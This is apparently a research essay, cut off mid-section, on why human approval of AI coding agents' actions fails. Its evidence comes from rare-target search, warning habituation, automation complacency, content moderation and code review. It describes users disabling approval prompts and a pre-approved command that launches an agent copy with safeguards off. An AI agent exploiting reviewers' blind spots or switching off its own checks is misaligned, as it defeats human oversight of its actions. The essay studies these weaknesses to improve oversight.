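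How often people miss a target may depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Agents' harmful actions could easily be that rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from OpenAI's use of its coding agent, Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval, and an automated checker refused 7 of those. Those 7 are about 1% of the 720 and cover every kind of problem, so any particular kind, such as uploading a password file, would be much rarer.

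The laboratory figures may not apply directly to approvals, because someone who approves commands seldom learns whether each decision was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after each answer whether it was right. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the effect in 106 people who received such feedback but not in 98 who didn't. But a long run of approvals after which nothing breaks is a kind of feedback, and radiologists, who don't immediately learn whether they were right either, showed a large effect in real clinical work.

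The other doubt is whether people miss these tools because they fail to see them or because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants press a key to reverse the answer they had just given. At the lowest frequency, this group missed 27% of tools before corrections and 10% after. Many people had evidently seen the tool just after pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that the problem persists in more complex, baggage-like pictures. Even so, the finding suggests a simple safeguard for approvals. If the software waits a few seconds after a "yes" before it runs a destructive command, the reviewer can take the answer back.

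Most other remedies have done badly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed to remove the effect, including showing searchers which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Mixing in known targets worked better. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students did 250 searches, a tenth of which contained a target, both with and without 50 extra searches. At least half of the extra searches contained a target, and all were followed by feedback. The students found more of the real targets with the extra searches, and false alarms stayed rare. False alarms rose in an older experiment that used bursts of frequent targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

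In a later experiment, though, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit went mostly to targets that resembled the planted ones. If a team plants only file deletions, its reviewers probably won't get better at noticing data leaks. The team could instead raise the base rate by removing harmless items. If someone could cut 100 actions to 30 without losing the 2 harmful ones, the base rate would rise from 2% to nearly 7%.

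### Repeated prompts stop being read

A reviewer with a high threshold still looks at the evidence, but after enough identical prompts she may stop looking. This is habituation, a decline in response to something that repeats without consequence. It happens even in animals with very simple nervous systems, and a reviewer doesn't have to be lazy or careless to experience it.

People ignore security warnings less often than is commonly believed. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), the largest early field study of these warnings, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past warnings about malicious software only 7% of the time in Firefox and 23% of the time in Chrome. The exception was Chrome's warning that it couldn't confirm a site's identity, which users clicked through 70% of the time, compared with 33% for the equivalent warning in Firefox.

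By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on the next visit. Akhawe and Felt suggested that Chrome users therefore saw more identity warnings and may have grown used to them. They couldn't prove it, since the browsers also differed in design and in who used them. Click-through rates, like approval rates, also don't show whether users made the right decision. Many identity warnings come from badly configured but harmless sites, so going ahead was often right.

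*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week by recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment that followed, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance varied from one time to the next.

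Approval prompts have most of the features that produce habituation. They appear often, are nearly always about something harmless, and usually show the same question in the same box whatever the command. They resemble Chrome's identity warnings more than the malware warnings that people heeded, which were rare and described a specific danger.

Randomly changing a prompt's colour or layout is therefore a weak remedy, although the experiment suggests it would help for a few weeks. It would be better to make the appearance depend on the content, so that a command that deletes shared data never looks like one that lists a folder. It would be better still not to ask for approval to list the folder. The most direct argument against full review in the research on attention is that people respond less to a harmful prompt after seeing many harmless ones. Clinicians who override most drug-safety alerts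 have the same problem.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the problems with automating a factory process and leaving a person to supervise it. Engineers automate the work because humans are unreliable, but still rely on a human to take over when the machine fails. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months only watching is less able to take over than one who has been running the plant by hand. She also has to take over in unusual situations, which require more skill than normal operation.

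*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on how well people supervise automation. Participants in a simple flight simulator steered, managed fuel, and monitored an automated system that dealt with engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants noticed about a third of the faults that the system failed to handle when its reliability was constant, compared with about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all of its failures.

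That last result suggests that people miss problems more because they choose to put their attention elsewhere than because they can't see them. People check a system less when it seems dependable and they have other work to do, which is efficient most of the time. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the evidence, found that complacency affected experts as well as beginners and that practice didn't cure it. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevented people from following a decision aid's wrong advice. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* cites simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the problem was available.

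The person who approves an agent's commands is usually in the same position as the busy participants in that experiment because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, she is overseeing the agent while using it for her own work. They cite research in which experienced developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who relies on these shortcuts can miss an action that departs from the plan or a fault that the tests don't cover.

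Newer experiments find similar deference to language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from a model. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, although all had been trained to use AI critically. The trial was small, but the analysts in Anthropic's experiment behaved similarly, mostly choosing whatever option their coding agent favoured.

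The evidence on lost skill is more limited. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. In Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without averaged 67%. This trial measured failure to acquire skills rather than loss of existing ones, but in either case a reviewer may not understand a command well enough to know she should refuse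 it.

Reviewers therefore need regular practice at doing the work themselves. The World Economic Forum piece also recommends this, comparing reviewers to pilots, who must sometimes fly without the autopilot. Reviewers also need to see the agent fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who experienced an automated aid's failures during training later checked it more thoroughly, though this didn't reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. Telling reviewers to be sceptical is easier, but there is little evidence that it works.

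### People switch the prompts off

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer sees the request. In practice, many people arrange not to. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code from June 2026 show how common this is:

- The share of active command-line users who had written a rule to skip some prompts, already 49.5%, was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% of active users allowed every command outright. Another 43% allowed everything that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which comes to nearly the same thing, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a direct command can.
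- 62% had at some point either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the checks.

The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test, so it is less alarming than it looks. Some of the sessions without checks probably ran in isolated environments, where skipping the prompts is reasonable because an agent could do little damage. The broad rules are harder to excuse, because many people who wrote them probably believed they were still reviewing the dangerous commands.

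OpenAI found the same behaviour in its own staff. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and asks before doing anything outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that these interruptions pushed users towards a mode without such limits, and that "a sizable minority" of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of the agent with its safeguards off. These users work at an AI company, so they probably knew the risk. Both companies were promoting automated checkers at the time, but users' settings files are stronger evidence than opinions about fatigue.

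Suppose that reviewers stop 60% of the harmful actions they see, and that harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions. If people skip the prompts in a quarter of sessions, reviewers stop only 45% of all harmful actions. The true figure could be lower, because people probably prefer to skip the prompts in long sessions, where the agent takes more actions.

An organisation can respond by locking the settings so that users can't switch the approval prompts off, and for some systems it should. But people who had already decided they couldn't keep up with the requests would then have to review every routine command again, and they would probably just click faster. The organisation can instead confine the agent to a sandbox where routine actions are safe and require approval only for actions outside it, which removes the reason for switching the prompts off. In OpenAI's sample, 93% of actions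 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. This arrangement formally ends full review, but the settings files suggest that many users had already stopped doing it.

### Does making decisions wear people out?

The term "approval fatigue" suggests another explanation, that each decision uses up some mental resource and makes later decisions worse. Psychologists call this decision fatigue. The most famous evidence for it is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined more than 1,100 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. About 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of each session. That share fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat.

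The study soon attracted criticism. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win parole, tended to appear at the end of a session. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones. Its simulations showed that judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would produce part of the decline even without fatigue. Evidence against the broader theory also appeared in 2016, when 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants tried to reproduce the standard finding that exerting self-control on one task weakens it on the next, and found an effect close to zero.

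Andersson and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of case order in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses' judgements about callers to a Swedish telephone health service, where the next caller goes to whichever nurse is free, so difficult cases don't collect at the end of a shift. They registered their predictions in advance and found no sign of the drift in judgements expected from decision fatigue. This removes a good reason to assume that making decisions lowers an approver's catch rate. It doesn't show that the rate holds steady through the day, because assessing callers isn't the same as looking for one bad command among a hundred good ones.

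If the sceptics are right, most of the case against full review still holds. The effect of rarity depends on what people expect to see, habituation on repetition, and deference on how reliable the system seems. None of these requires a mental resource that runs out. Settings files also show that some users have switched off the prompts, whatever their reason. Researchers have reproduced the vigilance decrement many times, so that finding stands too, but the theory that exhausted mental resources explain it loses some support. Of the proposed causes, the decrement already fit approval prompts least well.

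Even a fall in the catch rate within a session, as in Anthropic's trial, can happen without fatigue. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 vigilance studies suggesting that people first overestimate how common signals are, then become stricter about what they count as one as they learn the true rate. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has learned that harmful ones are rare and has also seen the same box 50 times.

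If reviewers miss harmful actions because making decisions tires them, regular breaks would restore most of the catch rate, and a large enough team with a good rota could review everything. If they miss them because harmful actions are rare and the work is repetitive, a rested reviewer will return to the same stream of mostly harmless requests and soon start missing harmful ones again. A team can test which explanation is closer to the truth by inserting harmful test requests at random just before and just after breaks and comparing the catch rates.

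## How much time each review gets: content moderation and other high-volume work

A rested, attentive reviewer can still miss a harmful action if she has to decide before she has seen enough. She can read the first few words of a command in two seconds, read all of it in a minute, and open the script it runs if she has five minutes. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy tradeoff. People can answer faster on less evidence, but they make more mistakes.

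In the simplest model, every second of review adds equally informative evidence, and a reviewer's sensitivity (the d′ of signal detection theory) grows with the square root of the time she spends. If two minutes per action gives her a d′ of 3 and she blocks 2% of harmless actions, she catches about 83% of the harmful ones. With only 14.4 seconds, her d′ drops to about 1.04, and she catches about 16% at the same rate of false blocks.

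Real reviews are less regular than this model. Another minute spent on a folder listing adds nothing, but a reviewer may need that minute to find the file containing the decisive fact about a script. The model predicts the direction of the effect, but the size has to be measured.

### The arithmetic of capacity

A reviewer has 14.4 seconds per action when 2,000 actions arrive in an eight-hour day, because 28,800 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 14.4. The same sum, turned round, gives the size of team that a chosen standard of review requires:

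reviewers needed = actions per day × minutes per action ÷ minutes each reviewer works

At two minutes per action, reviewing 2,000 actions takes 4,000 minutes. A reviewer who works an eight-hour day without pausing has 480 minutes, so finishing in a day takes 8.3 reviewers. If breaks and meetings leave each reviewer six hours, it takes 11.1.

With too few reviewers, a backlog builds up. One person who spends two minutes on each action gets through 240 a day and falls 1,760 behind. After a five-day week, she has 8,800 actions waiting, nearly 37 days' work. Few people would keep to two minutes under that pressure. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) summarise earlier research that found people with more to do tend to speed up, skip some tasks and do others less thoroughly, and that long periods of overload can also slow them down. A team can therefore end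 up with both hasty decisions and long delays.

Queues form even when a team has enough reviewers on average, because requests arrive in bursts. For one reviewer, with requests arriving at random and review times that vary widely, a standard formula gives

average wait = average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

where the busy share is the fraction of her time that she spends reviewing. With two-minute reviews, the average wait is 8 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time and 38 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. Short waits therefore require some idle reviewers, whom a manager may be tempted to cut. The person whose agent has stopped to wait for approval will be pressing for a quick answer too.

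### Patent examiners and food inspectors

The US Patent Office has in effect tested what happens when an employer cuts the time for each review. It sets how long an examiner should spend on an application based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts that time by roughly 10% to 15%. For artificial intelligence applications, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

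Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used records of 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. As their time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the analysis. The overall grant rate was 68%. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners probably did not receive better ones.

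An examiner who can't set out a reason for refusing a patent has to grant it, so approval is the default when time runs out. The drop in refusals after promotion was mainly in refusals for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step. Within a grade, grant rates eventually drifted down as examiners gained experience, then jumped again at the next promotion. A shortage of time would produce both patterns.

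Lighter supervision is the main rival explanation. The last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own decisions, and supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks before that. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no new authority, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. In a comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) cautioned that it is very hard to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience, especially in the lower grades. No one re-examined the extra patents to see whether they were invalid. Owners were less likely to pay to renew patents granted by examiners in the higher grades, but this is indirect evidence of invalidity.

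Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of food-safety inspections at restaurants and other food businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, or about 9% fewer by the fourth. They cited 5.07% fewer when an inspection risked running past the usual end of their workday. According to a further analysis, the inspectors weren't simply leaving the cleaner places until later.

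Tiredness could explain the decline during the day, but the drop near the end of a shift looks more like hurry. The effects are modest. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, estimates that inspectors would find 11% more violations if these schedule effects disappeared and another effect doubled, namely their tendency to be stricter after visiting a badly run business. Patent examiners and food inspectors are professionals who spend far longer on each case than anyone spends on an approval prompt, yet less time or more hurry was still associated with fewer objections.

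### How posts reach a moderator

Content moderators spend minutes or seconds on each item. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that around 15,000 people reviewed over 2 million items a day for Meta at the end of 2021. That is about 133 items per reviewer, or 3.6 minutes per item in an eight-hour day. If only five-sevenths of the reviewers were at work on a given day, the average falls to about 2.6 minutes.

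A moderator may need a few seconds to recognise a nude photograph and much longer to decide whether a joke between classmates is bullying, so an average review time is different from a fixed limit on each review. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes how the company distributes posts among reviewers but gives no time limit for each post, so the patent study remains the better evidence on the effects of fixed time limits.

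Moderators see only a small part of what people post. Meta's users share billions of items a day, and reviewing just one billion of them for 30 seconds each would take more than a million people. Software therefore checks posts first, removing those it judges to be clear violations and sending some of the doubtful ones to people. Posts that need particular knowledge go to the queue of a moderator with the right language or subject expertise, who can pass the hardest to a specialist.

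Moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta (2024) acknowledges that this meant too many minor or plainly harmless posts and too few of the most dangerous ones. The company now ranks posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Avadhanula and colleagues give the core of the calculation as

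value of removing a post = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity

The constant keeps a very severe post from falling to the bottom of the list just because few people are likely to see it. Harmless posts have a severity of zero. Since a post can do harm while it waits, the system moves the posts whose estimated value is changing fastest to the top.

Better ranking can substitute for more reviewers. In a 2021 trial covering about 2.1 million reviews, a new way of combining the software's risk scores raised the total value of the reviewed posts by 13% with the same number of staff. Matching that result with the old ranking would have taken about 780,000 more hours of review a year, or about 390 full-time jobs. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true saving could be much smaller.

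### What platforms know about their mistakes

A platform can check its moderators with seeded posts, random audits, and counts of decisions reversed on appeal. These methods produce very different error rates, mostly because the rates have different denominators.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would try to make fewer moderation mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten items it removed in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of items a day that month. At two million a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 errors daily.

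This figure combines decisions by software with decisions by people, so it doesn't measure how often hurried moderators go wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company switched off error-prone automated systems, required more confidence before a removal and added layers of review, which halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. These remedies suggest that software caused a good part of the problem.

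Meta now publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a random sample of removed items. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one removal in ten was wrong that quarter, and that these mistakes amounted to less than 0.1% of everything posted. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. None of these figures covers harmful posts that Meta left up.

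The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Recall here is the share of violating posts that the system identified. These are some of the results:

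| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's system could be right 98.9% of the time and still miss almost every violation, because violations are rare. If its three figures describe the same set of posts, only about 1.1% of those posts broke a rule, so software that approved everything would have been nearly as accurate.

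The table is a poor guide to which platform moderates best. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the law doesn't define accuracy, and Trujillo and colleagues found gaps and inconsistencies in every platform's reporting. The figures also describe software, so they don't directly measure how well people review.

Error rates look much higher among decisions that users contest. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them under the Act. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could examine the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The figure was 52% when the platform had removed a post and 63% when it had left one up.

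Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with Meta in 55% of disputes over Facebook removals, while Meta's precision figure implies that only about 9% of removals are wrong. Both figures can be right if people whose posts were wrongly removed are about 12 times as likely to take a dispute to the Centre as people whose posts were rightly removed. The two bodies may also read the rules differently.

Appeals can't give an overall error rate, but they can give a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, use the example of a platform that removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be mistakes, and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. Even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong by the platform's own admission. Some reversals might not be real corrections, for example if staff restored posts as a goodwill gesture,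 but more than 36.2% of them would have to be of that kind for the platform to have kept its promise. Since many people never appeal, a low number of reversals wouldn't show that the platform made few mistakes.

### Haste or disagreement about the rule

A moderator may wrongly remove a post because she overlooked something in a hurry. She may also have read it carefully but understood the rule differently from the person who checked her decision. More time reduces hurried mistakes, but settling a disagreement about what the rule means requires a clearer rule or someone with the authority to decide.

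How reviewers interpret a rule can change an error rate substantially. At the end of 2025, the share of Instagram views that contained adult nudity or sexual activity appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples.

A team can find out why reviewers disagreed by giving the same cases back to them with no time limit and without showing their earlier answers. If the reviewers now agree, they probably decided too quickly the first time. If they still disagree, the rule is unclear or the screen shows too little information. Turan's simulated reviewers disagreed about many commands even without time pressure. The team should also record how often the first two reviewers differ, because the final label doesn't show their disagreement once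 a third person breaks the tie.

Agreement between reviewers and auditors doesn't prove that a decision was correct. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform's auditors share its rulebook and training, so they may make the same mistakes as its reviewers. An organisation that trains its reviewers and auditors together should occasionally have an outsider label part of the audit sample.

### Estimating what got through

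People can't check every post, so platforms use samples to estimate how much harmful material remains. Facebook (2019) described a method that samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Staff then label how much of the sampled content shouldn't have been on the site.

Suppose 100 posts break the rules. Ninety-nine would get 10 views each and one would get 100,000. If moderators remove the 99 before anyone sees them but miss the popular one, they stop 99% of the harmful posts but only about 1% of the harmful views. By the middle of 2026, Meta estimated that 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook contained adult nudity or sexual activity, and 0.20% to 0.21% contained violent or graphic material.

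This measure also reflects delays in review. Facebook lists four reasons why people see harmful content: they see it before anyone detects or reports it, they see it while it waits for review, a reviewer or system makes a mistake, or nobody ever detects it. A catch rate covers only the mistakes. If moderators doubled the time they spent on each post and made fewer errors, people could still see more harmful content because posts would wait longer for review.

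### What carries over to agents' actions

The same capacity arithmetic applies to agents, but the volume can grow much faster. One person can start ten agents in a morning, and if each makes 200 requests a day, they fill the 2,000-action queue with no added reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail.

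A post usually stays visible while it waits for review, so delay lets the harm grow. An agent that needs approval, however, can't take the action until someone answers, so delay mostly just slows its user down. An organisation can therefore reasonably hold a dangerous command for an hour, provided that the user can't avoid the wait by switching the prompts off.

Platforms can also correct a late or mistaken decision more easily than an AI agent's reviewers can. Taking down a post after a day still prevents later views, and a moderator can restore a post removed by mistake. But nobody can unsend an agent's email, or recover a database it deleted if there was no backup. Moderation relies heavily on review after the fact, which suits an agent's actions only when they can be reversed.

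An agent's actions also have nothing quite like view counts. Listing a folder and deleting a live database each count as one action, so a simple random sample is equally likely to include either. To estimate harm rather than count errors, an auditor has to give more weight to the actions that can do the most damage.

Complaints also help measure errors in the review of agents' commands, but they reveal wrongful blocks more reliably than wrongful approvals. A user notices at once when a reviewer blocks a harmless command, just as someone notices when their post disappears. When a reviewer approves a harmful command, there may be no complaint until someone discovers the damage, and perhaps not even then. Reported incidents therefore give only a minimum count of the harmful commands that reviewers missed, just as successful appeals give only a minimum count of wrongful removals. A month without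 reported incidents is weak evidence that reviewers are catching everything.

The time a moderator needs for a post is also a poor guide to how long a reviewer will need for an agent's command. Moderators can judge many posts just by looking at them, while a command may be safe or disastrous depending on what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier. But an agent's actions belong to one task, and a reviewer who understands it may get through twenty related commands faster than twenty unrelated posts.

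An organisation can measure how long its reviewers need by giving them test requests with planted problems under different time limits and finding the point at which more time stops raising the share of problems they catch. If that point is 60 seconds, a reviewer who spends six hours a day reviewing can properly examine 360 actions, however many the agents propose.

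## Telling a real review from a rubber stamp: evidence from code review

Many software firms require a second person to approve every change to a shared program, which makes code review one of the longest-running tests of full review. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, which lists the lines she wants to add and remove. Automated tests run on the new version while a colleague reads the change, comments on particular lines, and either asks for corrections or approves it. Someone then merges the change into the shared program. If it causes trouble later, the team can revert it by making another change that undoes it.

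A pull request usually contains far more than a single agent command, and a reviewer may spend an hour on one, so catch rates from code review don't transfer directly to approval prompts. Code review is useful evidence because platforms such as GitHub record every approval, comment and timestamp, and teams eventually discover many of the faults that reviewers let through. Researchers can therefore check whether code that got a cursory review tends to have more faults.

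### Coverage and participation

Coverage is the share of changes that someone reviewed, while participation is how much reviewers examined each change. Requiring approval for every change can bring coverage to 100% even if no one reads the code.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) measured review coverage and participation in three large open-source projects, Qt (a framework for building applications), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component (a folder of code) in the six months after a release. They used a regression model to estimate how that count varied with review, allowing for factors such as the component's size, complexity and earlier defects.

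Components with higher review coverage tended to have fewer later defects, but coverage improved the model significantly in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one later defect in a typical component if developers had reviewed less than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they had reviewed less than 6%. The researchers rounded every positive fraction up, so a prediction of 0.1 defects counted as one.

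The raw counts in the paper make it possible to compare components in which every change had a review with all the others.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

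Only Qt 5.1.0 had significantly fewer defects in its fully reviewed components. The counts aren't adjusted for how much work went into each component, which may be why full review looks harmful in ITK. Still, nearly one in five fully reviewed components of Qt 5.0.0 had a defect.

To study participation separately, McIntosh and colleagues kept only the fully reviewed components, which left too few in VTK to analyse. They counted changes approved only by their own author, changes approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and changes approved without comment from a colleague. In all three remaining releases, components with a larger share of undiscussed changes had more defects. Self-approval was linked to defects in one Qt release, and hasty approval in the other. The largest estimate was for Qt 5.0.0, where the model predicted five defects in a typical component if authors alone had approved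 at least 84% of its changes.

Weak review may not have caused all of these defects. Several of the Qt components with little review discussion existed to support an older version, and a team that has lost interest in a component may also test it less. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) added reviewers' expertise to the analysis and found that it was also linked to software quality. A report that a team reviews 100% of its changes therefore leaves out how closely the reviewers looked and how well they knew the code.

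### Older findings on size, speed and what reviewers notice

The best-known advice on the pace of code review comes from a study at Cisco in the 2000s, analyzed by Smart Bear, a company that sold code-review software. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's account in AgileConnection, reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once they had more than 200 lines to read, and advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. A book review in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, adds that engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less, and that their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour.

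The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so large changes may have had fewer defects per line. Reviewers also need time to write up the defects they find, so a slow review could be the result of finding defects rather than the cause. The article leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to a book for them.

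Older research also found that reviewers mostly notice problems that wouldn't make a program fail. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects found in industry and student code reviews. About 75% didn't affect what the software visibly did, and fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study at Microsoft found that developers valued review for improving changes and sharing knowledge, but complained that reviews often focused on minor logic errors instead of deeper design problems.

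Both studies predate coding agents, but they affect how to interpret newer studies. A comment is evidence that the reviewer looked at the code, though not that she would have caught a dangerous fault. A team's reviewers could also start leaving far fewer comments without an immediate rise in serious failures.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged changes per engineer. Ten months later, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. The company's total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

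| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have handled the extra demand by approving more changes without comment. Even among the changes that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

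Some of this was company policy, because late in the study the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. People did not simply approve the AI-written code they did review. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

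### What a steady revert rate means

Despite the thinner review, the share of the company's changes that were reverts didn't rise, and even declined slightly. One reading is that the lost reviews had been adding little. To judge that, it helps to split the revert rate into its parts:

revert rate = share of merged changes that are faulty × share of those faults that someone notices × share of noticed faults that the team undoes rather than repairs

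If 4% of changes are faulty, and people notice half of the faults and revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% and people still notice half of the faults but revert only a quarter of those, the rate is still 1%. A team could plausibly revert fewer of the faults it notices when an AI tool can write a repair in minutes.

The company's figures are compatible with that shift. After allowing for stable differences between developers, He and colleagues estimate that by the end of the study, AI use had raised the number of bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes and 1.4 times for reverts. However, the additional fixes might have been for old bugs, and AI tools write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written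 changes. In the week after developers merged such a change, fixes were no more over-represented than new features, which counts against a surge of quick repairs, but the researchers couldn't link a fix to the code it repaired.

A steady revert rate has two other possible explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, as the older research suggests. In that case, the harm from losing their comments would appear later, in code that is harder to change.

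The steady revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It is weak evidence that review remained sound, especially for faults that nobody notices quickly, such as security holes. With 3.1 times as many changes, a steady rate also means about three times as many reverts. To find out whether review still works, the company could plant known faults or have experts re-examine a random sample of merged changes.

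### How people review changes that agents write

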